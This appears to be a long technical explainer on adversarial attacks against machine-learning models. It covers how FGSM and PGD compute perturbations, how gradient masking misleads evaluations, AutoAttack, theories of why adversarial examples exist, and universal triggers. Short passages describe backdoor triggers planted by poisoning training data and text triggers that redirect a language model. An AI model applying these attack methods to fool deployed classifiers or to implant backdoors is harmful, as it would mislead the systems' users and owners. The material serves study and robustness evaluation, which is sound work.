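# How FGSM, PGD and trigger attacks affect deployed AI models, and why risk frameworks rate them high

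## What is an adversarial input, and what must an attacker know to make one?

An adversarial input is data that someone has deliberately altered so that an AI model gives a wrong output, or an output the attacker chose. The data can be a photograph, a sound recording, an email or a prompt to a chatbot, and people often cannot tell the altered version from the original. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed photographs by a typical 1.7 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered photograph in their printed examples an ostrich. They called such inputs "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

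Attackers compute adversarial changes to an input with methods such as FGSM (Fast Gradient Sign Method) and PGD (Projected Gradient Descent), or they attach a trigger, a reusable pattern that has the same effect on many inputs. CORTEX, a 2025 framework for scoring AI risk, puts susceptibility to all of these attacks in its highest technical bands.

Spam filters were vulnerable to adversarial inputs long before deep networks were. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, took a standard filter that missed 94 of 481 spam messages and let a simulated spammer, who knew the filter completely, add up to 20 words to each message. The filter then missed all 481. For some years afterwards researchers hoped that more complex, nonlinear models would hold up better. Early in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to confirm this when their most aggressive attack on one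 such detector of malicious PDF files got only 0.025% of the files through. Later that year two groups independently and successfully attacked nonlinear models, including neural networks. As Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, Szegedy's group wanted to see what a deep network looks for in a picture. It searched for the smallest change that would alter the label, expecting the object or its background to change visibly, but found changes that people could barely see. The other group, which included Šrndić and Laskov, set out to evade malware detectors, as described in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published in 2013).

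### Weights, loss and the input gradient

Both groups relied on a quantity that is easiest to see in a very small model. Take a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model holds one weight per pixel, plus a constant b. It multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds everything up to get a score:

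s = w·x + b

A positive score means "3" and a negative score means "7". The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), turns the score into a probability, so a score of 4 means a 98% probability of "3".

Training sets the model's weights. Each training image has a correct label y, say +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7, and the loss for that image is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the model's score. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss changes with each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times to produce the trained model.

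An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. That gradient has one number per pixel, and for this classifier it is

∂loss/∂xⱼ = −y · σ(−ys) · wⱼ

The factor multiplying wⱼ is the same for all 784 pixels, so the sign of a pixel's weight determines whether to brighten or darken it. For an image of a 3, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights raises the same loss that training lowers by adjusting the weights.

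Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that every weight has size 0.05 and the image scores 4. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 0.0125 per pixel, or 9.8 across all 784 pixels. (This ignores black pixels that cannot go any darker.) The score drops to −5.8, the probability of "3" falls from 98% to 0.3%, and the loss rises from 0.02 to 5.8. If the attacker chose each direction at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the total change would typically be about 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, too small to change the label.

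Real classifiers behave this way. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a classifier of this kind to tell 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction raised the error rate to 99%. In digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, accuracy was still 51% under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced it to zero.

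A deep network has millions or billions of weights and no simple formula for its gradient, but backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, can compute the input gradient. This takes roughly as much computation as one training step. FGSM and PGD are two methods that use this gradient to alter an image.

### How large a change counts

The perturbation, written δ, is what the attacker adds to the original input x to get x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and it means nothing until someone says how to measure size. Researchers mostly use two measures, which mathematicians call norms:

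- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel: max |δⱼ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: √(Σ δⱼ²).

Image papers very often use a budget of 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Standard image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a mid-grey pixel at 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The budget of 0.25 that defeated the digit classifier is about 64 levels, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that nearly every pixel in a digit image is either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits without trouble.

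A model that withstands small changes to every pixel, within an L∞ budget, may still fail against large changes to a few pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 8 levels each gives an L2 distance of 28 × 8 = 224 levels. With the same L2 budget, an attacker could instead change a single pixel by 224 levels, taking it almost from black to white.

Neither norm fits every kind of data. Dalvi's spammer had a budget of 20 words. Biggio and colleagues let their attacker add keywords to a PDF but not remove any, since deleting an embedded object tends to corrupt the file. An attacker also doesn't have to use the smallest change that works. An input that barely crosses the line between two labels fails as soon as the defender shifts the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget and aims for a mistake the model makes with high confidence. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception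 about evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, is that adversarial inputs should be minimally changed. Szegedy's group looked for minimal changes because it was studying how stable networks are, not testing their security.

### Attacks on a finished model and attacks on its training

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes earlier, by slipping altered examples into the training data or by changing the model's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, uses this difference in timing as one of its main ways of classifying attacks.

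Trigger attacks can use either evasion or poisoning. In evasion, the attacker searches a trained, untampered model for a universal trigger, which is one pattern that changes the model's output on many different inputs. It might be a faint texture that makes an image classifier mislabel most photographs, or a string of text that changes a language model's output whatever prompt it follows. In poisoning, the attacker uses altered training data to give the model a backdoor trigger. For example, they might paste a small patch onto some training images and relabel them all as one class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class and otherwise behaves normally.

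The word "trigger" covers both attacks because they look alike in use. Someone adds a fixed pattern to an input and the output changes. The pattern doesn't have to be recomputed for each input, and the person adding it needs no knowledge of the model. The attacks differ in where the weakness came from, and so in who could have put it there and what might remove it. A backdoor attacker also needs more access, to both the training process and the later inputs.

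### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute an input gradient. Researchers sort attackers by how much they know about the model, and the levels below apply to models in use today.

**White-box access** means full knowledge of the model. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models, so anyone can download one and compute gradients on their own machine, as often as they like and without Meta seeing any queries. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in their definition of white-box access, but they still count open weights as providing it, even though most companies that publish weights keep the training data private. That is sensible here because an attacker can compute gradients from the weights without the training data.

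**Grey-box access** means the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. For example, in 2025 the AI search company Perplexity launched a version of its Sonar model that it had built by further training Llama 3.3, and it did not publish the new weights. An attacker knows the network's design and starting weights but can only guess how much the further training changed those weights.

**Black-box access** means the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The standard example is OpenAI's GPT models, sold through an API (the interface other programs use to send requests). Biggio and Roli point out that even with this access, anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can usually guess what sort of pictures it trained on.

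Early evidence suggests that withholding details of a model from attackers protects it less than one would hope. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues first gave the attacker full knowledge of a linear detector, and adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file through. They then withheld the weights and training data. The attacker used the detector to label 100 sample files, trained a substitute on those labels and attacked the substitute. Files that fooled the substitute fooled the real detector almost as often, an effect researchers call transfer. The attacker still knew which features the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, so this was a grey-box result, and the model was small.

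### Why text is harder to alter than pixels

People won't notice a pixel changing from 128 to 129, but text has no equivalent small change. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 of them. The model stores an embedding for each token, which is a row of learned numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and all later computation uses those rows.

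The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but if an attacker follows it and changes an embedding by 0.01, the result is a row of numbers that matches no token, so nobody can type it into a chat window. The attacker has to replace one whole token with another, whose embedding may be far from the original. Biggio and colleagues met the same obstacle with keyword counts, which must be whole numbers. They used the gradient as a guide and moved to the permitted neighbour that best aligned with it. Attackers need some such guide because there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 GPT-2 tokens.

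Token swaps are also usually noticeable and can change a sentence's meaning, so a budget like 8/255 has no direct counterpart in text. Researchers instead limit the number of changed words or require that the meaning stay the same. How much the visibility of these changes protects a model depends on whether another person has to read the text. A spammer's message must stay readable, but someone trying to get around a chatbot's restrictions can add a line of gibberish because no one else has to read it.

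### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The 3-versus-7 classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 98.4% and a robust accuracy of 1% at an L∞ budget of 0.25.

Attack success rates depend on what researchers choose to count as an attempt. Dalvi's filter missed 94 spam messages before anyone altered them. Suppose the spammer had then altered the other 387 and got 194 of them past the filter. The success rate would be 50% counting only the messages that needed an attack, or 60% counting all 481. The number of tries matters too. An attacker who needs a hundred attempts per target succeeds on only 1% of attempts but may still break every target. With a chatbot, someone must also decide whether each answer counts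 as a success.

Robust accuracy is also only as informative as the attack used to measure it. When Biggio and colleagues first ran their attack on neural networks, the networks seemed much more robust than the other classifiers because the gradient was close to zero over large regions and the attack stalled after a few steps. The researchers then added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones. The attack made progress again, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower. Biggio and Roli also advise against relying on a single value of the budget ε. They plot accuracy as ε grows, because the model that scores best on clean data may lose accuracy fastest under attack.

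## How do FGSM and PGD find the change that makes a model fail?

FGSM and PGD both look for the perturbation of an input x that raises the loss most while staying within an L∞ budget ε. Trying every perturbation is infeasible, because even if each of the 784 pixels in a digit image could only move up or down by exactly ε, there would be about 10^236 combinations. FGSM treats the model as linear near x, which reduces the search to one calculation. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

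### One step on a straight-line approximation

Call the gradient of the loss at the original input g, with one number gⱼ per pixel. Close to x, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

L(x) doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the rest of the sum large. Each term involves a single pixel, which lets the attacker settle every pixel on its own. Where gⱼ is positive, the best allowed change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best is −ε. Either way δⱼ = ε·sign(gⱼ), so the whole attack is

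x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

where ∇ₓL is the usual notation for g. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of all the sizes |gⱼ|.

The formula ignores the size of each gⱼ because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing a pixel that hardly matters doesn't reduce how much the others can change. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t computes the loss for t instead and subtracts the signed step, which makes t more likely.

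FGSM finds the true worst case on the linear 3-versus-7 classifier but only approximates it on a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work anyway, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. They used ε = 0.25 to attack a type of nonlinear network called maxout on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1 on rescaled data. FGSM needs one backpropagation pass per image, whereas Szegedy's group had run a separate optimisation for each one.

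### Why tiny changes add up

The digit classifier failed because hundreds of small shifts added up, and a larger image gives the attacker many more of them to add. A common input size for image classifiers is 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear model scores such a photograph, its weights have an average size of 0.001 (an invented figure), and the attacker has the usual budget of 8/255. Pushing every number in the harmful direction shifts the score by

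150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

The photograph's score falls from +2 to −2.7, which lowers the model's confidence in the right label from 88% to 6%. A change of four brightness levels out of 255 would have been enough to make the score negative.

With the same weights, a digit image of 784 pixels would shift by only 0.025. For n inputs with average weight size m, Goodfellow and colleagues give the shift as ε·m·n, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε. This assumes that the weights don't shrink as n grows. If m fell in proportion to 1/n, a larger image would be no easier to attack than a small one.

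### Where one step goes wrong

The straight-line approximation holds only near the original input, and with a large budget FGSM moves far from it. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 2δ². The gradient at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM increases δ. With ε = 1, it moves straight to δ = 1, where the change in the loss is 1 − 2 = −1. The loss has fallen, so the model is more confident in the right answer than it was before the attack. FGSM overshoots the best choice, δ = 0.25, which raises the loss by 0.125.

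PGD avoids this by taking shorter steps:

1. Pick a random starting point by adding a random number between −ε and +ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project. If a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest allowed value, and keep every pixel in the valid range from 0 to 1.
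5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

One round of PGD is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. The code library *Torchattacks* (2020) implements the attack in this form. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

In the one-pixel example, suppose for simplicity that PGD starts at δ = 0, with α = 0.25. The first step lands on δ = 0.25, where the gradient is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, so PGD stops at the maximum. If the budget is only ε = 0.2, the first step still goes to 0.25, but the projection brings it back to 0.2, where the loss is up by 0.12. The gradient there is still positive, so the next step goes to 0.45 and the projection returns it to 0.2 again. FGSM also lands on 0.2 with this budget. PGD gains nothing over FGSM when the budget is so small that the loss keeps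 rising all the way to its edge.

### From iterated FGSM to PGD

The iterative version originally had no random start. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied FGSM repeatedly in steps of one brightness level and clipped each pixel to its allowed range after every step. They took 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels and 20 steps for a budget of 16. They ran the attacks on Inception v3, a Google image classifier, with all 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes.

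FGSM roughly halved Inception's accuracy on photographs at a budget of only 2 levels. Raising the budget to 32 levels hardly lowered accuracy further, which is consistent with overshooting. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128 levels, where the noise hides the picture from people too. The iterative attack did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48 levels. A variant that steered each photograph towards the label with the lowest predicted probability made Inception mislabel most images at small budgets.

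Kurakin and colleagues then printed the altered images, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the photographs. They used 102 randomly chosen images per attack, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

| Attack, with a budget of 16 levels | Accuracy on the altered files | Accuracy on photographs of the printouts |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% |
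| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% |

For comparison, Inception correctly classified between 71% and 80% of the photographed originals. The iterative attacks fooled the model more often than FGSM on digital files, but less often on photographed prints. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many small steps produce a subtler perturbation, which depends on exact pixel values that a printer and a camera don't preserve. So the attack that does best in a benchmark is not always the best one against a camera, at least when the attacker doesn't account for the printing.

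Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added the random start and made PGD the standard test. A deep network's loss has many separate peaks, so they tested whether PGD finds the worst perturbation or just a nearby bad one. For several test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points inside the budget. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points would be, but the loss at each was nearly the same. They therefore conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher peaks. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because there could still be a rare, much higher peak that gradient methods seldom reach.

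A model's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on correctly labelled PGD images got 87.3% of unaltered photographs right. With a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The paper's MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3, had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 89.3% when PGD ran for 100 steps from each of 20 random starts and the worst result for each image was counted.

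PGD's step size and number of steps have to be large enough for the attack to use its full budget. With a budget of 8 levels, seven steps of 2 levels are enough because they can move a pixel up to 14 levels from its original value. Seven steps of half a level can move it only 3.5, so testing with those settings would make any model look more robust than it is.

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on FGSM images alone. When the allowed change was large, these networks learned to handle the narrow range of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. A model can pass an FGSM test and fail a PGD test because FGSM checks a single point on the edge of the allowed region, and training can make the model correct at that point while leaving it wrong at the points around it.

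### When the gradient misleads the attacker

PGD, like FGSM, depends on gradients, so it can stall where they are close to zero, as the early attack by Biggio and colleagues did on neural networks. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but the model is no harder to fool.

Multiplying the weights and the constant b of the 3-versus-7 classifier from the previous section by 10 makes every score ten times larger without changing its sign. The new classifier therefore gives the same labels, and the same perturbations fool it. But the 3 that scored 4 now scores 40, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability p to exactly 1. The gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so it becomes zero for every pixel, and a signed step leaves the image unchanged. A random start doesn't help, because with a budget of 0.25 it typically moves the score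 by about 2, which still leaves it near 40. The test would record the image as robust even though it is still vulnerable.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers had reported robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on broken gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits the designers had chosen.

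Some defences passed the image through an operation that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as normal but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. With each pixel allowed to change by up to about 8 levels, their attack reduced accuracy to zero, whereas the designers' own attack had left it at 50%.

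Randomness can also make a gradient misleading. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one random draw pointed the wrong way for the next. Attackers averaged the gradient over a sample of draws and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, although the defence's designers had called an attack over all the possible draws computationally impossible. Another defence, PixelDefend, cleaned up each image with a generative model before classifying it. Gradients vanish or explode over such a long computation, so the attackers treated the cleaning step as if it changed nothing when they worked backwards through it to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 9%, from the 46% PixelDefend's designers had reported.

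Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make a reader suspicious of a robustness result:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the budget doesn't raise the attack success rate, or an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%.

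A working attack should rule out each of these. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which a classifier can label correctly only by luck. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That paper used only FGSM, which was too weak an attack.

### AutoAttack as a standard test

Checking for symptoms takes effort, and the people doing it are usually the defence's designers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to create a test that doesn't depend on the designers' choices. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

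Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses one step size, so it can stall. In the one-pixel example, a step of 0.1 from δ = 0 reaches 0.2, then 0.3, and then keeps bouncing between the two, missing the peak at 0.25. Halving the step to 0.05 would let it reach the peak. The AutoAttack version starts with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far.

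One of the two PGD versions also replaces the usual loss, to deal with the rounding problem. A classifier produces one raw score per class, known as a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. With z_y for the logit of the correct class and z₁ and z₃ for the largest and third-largest logits, the new loss in its basic form is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the new loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 10 still gives −0.5, so inflating a model's scores doesn't hide its gradient. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the PGD version with the usual loss left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, close to the 81.30% for unaltered images, while the version with the new loss left 41.16%. AutoAttack itself uses this loss to target nine wrong classes in turn.

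The other two attacks work differently, in case PGD fails against a model. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses no gradient. It tries random changes and uses the model's output scores to decide which to keep, for up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, excluding defences with a random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. In the most extreme case, a CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss but 0% under AutoAttack. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. On MNIST, Square Attack did more damage than either version of PGD on eight of the nine models and matched the stronger version on the other. This is one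 of Athalye's warning signs and suggests that earlier MNIST results from gradient attacks alone overstated robustness.

AutoAttack doesn't close the gap entirely. Croce and Hein had to adapt it for defences with a random component, by averaging 20 gradients per step and leaving out FAB, so "no tuning" holds only for models without one. A fixed test also can't be tailored to each new defence. Athalye and colleagues argue that a designer should finish with an adaptive attack, devised after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

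### What a comparison on five networks shows

Untuned attacks can give misleading results even on undefended models. In *Testing the limits*, Zarras (2025) ran FGSM, PGD and two other attacks on five image classifiers, ranging from a network with three fully connected layers to VGG11, an eleven-layer design from 2014. The test data were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost, averaged over five runs, with FGSM before the slash and PGD after it.

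| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 68 / 33 | 54 / 24 | 24 / 32 |
| LeNet | 11 / 1 | 43 / 25 | 29 / 37 |
| Simple CNN | 84 / 86 | 64 / 45 | 43 / 43 |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 / 3 | 65 / 75 | 3 / 11 |
| VGG11 | 4 / 15 | 60 / 74 | 31 / 38 |

FGSM did more damage than PGD in 6 of the 15 cases. PGD can fall behind FGSM when its steps are too few or too small to reach the edge of the budget, when it gets stuck, or when the two attacks run with different budgets. Zarras used the same settings for all five networks and acknowledges that tuning PGD's step size could have made it stronger, but explains the differences mostly by network design. For instance, Zarras credits LeNet's resistance to PGD to its convolutional and pooling layers, which is hard to accept when LeNet lost 11 points on MNIST to FGSM, the simpler attack, and 1 point to PGD, the stronger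 one. The table is therefore good evidence that the settings matter, but only weak evidence about which designs are robust.

The results for the other two attacks are also inconclusive. DeepFool repeatedly moves an input towards the nearest boundary between labels until the label changes. It caused the largest accuracy losses, averaging 63 points, but it has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, and Zarras notes that they were easier to see. Its reported loss for LeNet on MNIST is 93 points, more than the 91% accuracy LeNet started with, so the tables contain at least some small errors. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for a very small perturbation that still changes the label. It is usually among the strongest attacks, but here it caused the smallest average loss, about 30 points.

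Another problem is that the networks scored only 18% to 61% on CIFAR-10 before any attack, whereas Mądry's network reached 95% with ordinary training. MobileNetV2, at 18%, did little better than guessing among ten classes, so its loss of 3 points under FGSM is almost no evidence of how robust it is. The experiment also tested no defences. Since all three datasets have just ten classes, it can't show how a classifier with thousands of labels would behave. Kurakin's ImageNet test is a better guide to that, although it used only one network.

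### Why do such inputs exist at all?

The attacks work whatever makes networks vulnerable, but the cause affects how hard the weakness is to fix. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier explanations blamed overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, and treated adversarial inputs as rare pockets of error scattered between normal inputs. The dimension argument shows how a linear model could fail, and FGSM's success on deep networks suggests that they behave similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed an image of a digit steadily along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels held over a wide stretch, whereas rare pockets of error would have produced them only briefly.

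Linearity can't fully explain why these attacks work. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, which a purely linear model would not allow. Thermometer encoding was designed specifically to break this linearity, but once Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient, a model using it was as easy to fool as a standard one. Linearity also doesn't explain why training produces weights that let small input changes add up to a wrong answer.

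In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as anything a model can compute from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows. They claim that real data contain many features that are useful but not robust, and that ordinary training picks them up because it rewards only accuracy.

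Suppose a texture too faint to see makes 1,000 particular pixels one level brighter in pictures of cats and one level darker in pictures of dogs, while each pixel also varies independently by about 20 levels. A single pixel is nearly worthless as evidence, but the average over all 1,000 varies by only about 0.6 levels, so its sign gives the right answer about 94% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can darken all 1,000 and move a cat's average from +1 to −7, which points strongly to a dog.

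Their main experiment tested whether the perturbations carry real information about the classes. They altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until a standard network put it in another class, then gave it that class as its label. A picture of a dog, for example, might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks wrongly labelled throughout. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. If the perturbations were quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing about the real classes and scored around 10%, the rate for guessing. It scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a network trained on normal data.

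Faint traces of visible features might have leaked into the altered pictures, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy could come from this. A second version of the experiment answers this objection fairly well. It always moved each class to the same wrong class, so all the altered dogs became "cats". Any network that relied on visible features would then call real dogs cats, so leakage would lower its score. The network still scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the network scored 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the second.

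Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of training set, reconstructing each picture to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly robust model, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data and not only from the training method. The result also suggests that robustness may reduce accuracy on normal inputs, because a robust model has to give up clues that help on them. Ilyas and colleagues note that this isn't inevitable, and describe an artificial dataset on which a model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

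The theory doesn't cover every adversarial input, as its proponents acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit non-robust features, and a network can't learn anything general from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are real features, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

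More recent work examines how the network represents features. A model often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that reads scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers. The features must then overlap, so activating one slightly shifts the reading of others. Suppose each shift is 0.05. A normal photograph that activates ten other features shifts a given reading by roughly 0.16, because some shifts are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. An attacker who activates a hundred features, all chosen to shift the reading in the same direction, shifts it by 5. This would explain why perturbations look like noise to people, since the attacker activates many unrelated features at once.

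Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, conclude from their experiments that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and they take seriously the possibility that it is the main one, though they say no explanation is yet widely accepted. Their account and the one from Ilyas and colleagues may describe the same process. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features and so less overlap. In Elimadi's experiments, the features that networks dropped interfered with others more, on average, than the ones they kept.

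## What is a trigger perturbation, and how is it found or planted?

An attacker prepares a trigger perturbation once and adds it to many inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen, whereas FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every input. Attackers find universal triggers by searching an untampered model, and plant backdoor triggers by tampering with a model's training.

### One perturbation for many images

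The search for a universal trigger is close to the problem PGD solves. With N sample images x₁ to x_N and their labels, the attacker looks for the one δ that gives the largest average loss:

maximise [L(x₁ + δ, y₁) + L(x₂ + δ, y₂) + … + L(x_N + δ, y_N)] / N, with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can take small steps and project after each one, as in PGD.

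A perturbation that shifts every image's score in the same direction can fool the linear 3-versus-7 classifier only on images from one side of the boundary. The perturbation from the first section lowers every score by 9.8, because its effect depends only on the weights and not on the image. If the 3s score 4 and the 7s score −4, the 3s drop to −5.8 and are classified as 7s. The 7s drop to −13.8, so the model is more certain of them than before.

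A classifier with 1,000 labels has far more boundaries to push images across. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for one perturbation that would change the label of most photographs. Their algorithm went through 10,000 training photographs one at a time instead of climbing the average loss directly. When the current perturbation didn't change a photograph's label, the algorithm found the smallest extra change that would, added it to the perturbation and brought the total back inside the budget. It repeated this until the perturbation fooled enough of the photographs.

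With a budget of 10 brightness levels, the perturbations changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, depending on which of six networks they targeted. The algorithm hadn't used any of those photographs, but the rates were almost the same as on the ones it had used. A perturbation computed from only 500 training photographs, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. These fooling rates count every changed label, including those that were already wrong, so they aren't the same as lost accuracy. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reported an average fooling rate of 93.36% on the networks it attacked, against 82.16% for the best earlier method.

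The universal perturbation fooled a network called CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random noise of the same L2 size fooled it on 10%. If the nearest boundary lay in an unrelated direction for each photograph, no single perturbation should do much better than noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore computed the direction from each photograph to its nearest boundary, and found that many of these directions overlap. A random perturbation built only from the 100 strongest shared directions, out of roughly 150,000 possible ones, fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. The photographs also tended to end up under a few "dominant" labels, much as the 3s all became 7s. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

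They also tried to remove the weakness by training the most vulnerable network for five more passes over the data, with universal perturbations added to about half of the images. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and after a second round of this training the rate was 80.0%. The training used only ten precomputed perturbations, a small sample given that shuffling the order of the photographs makes the algorithm produce a different, almost unrelated one.

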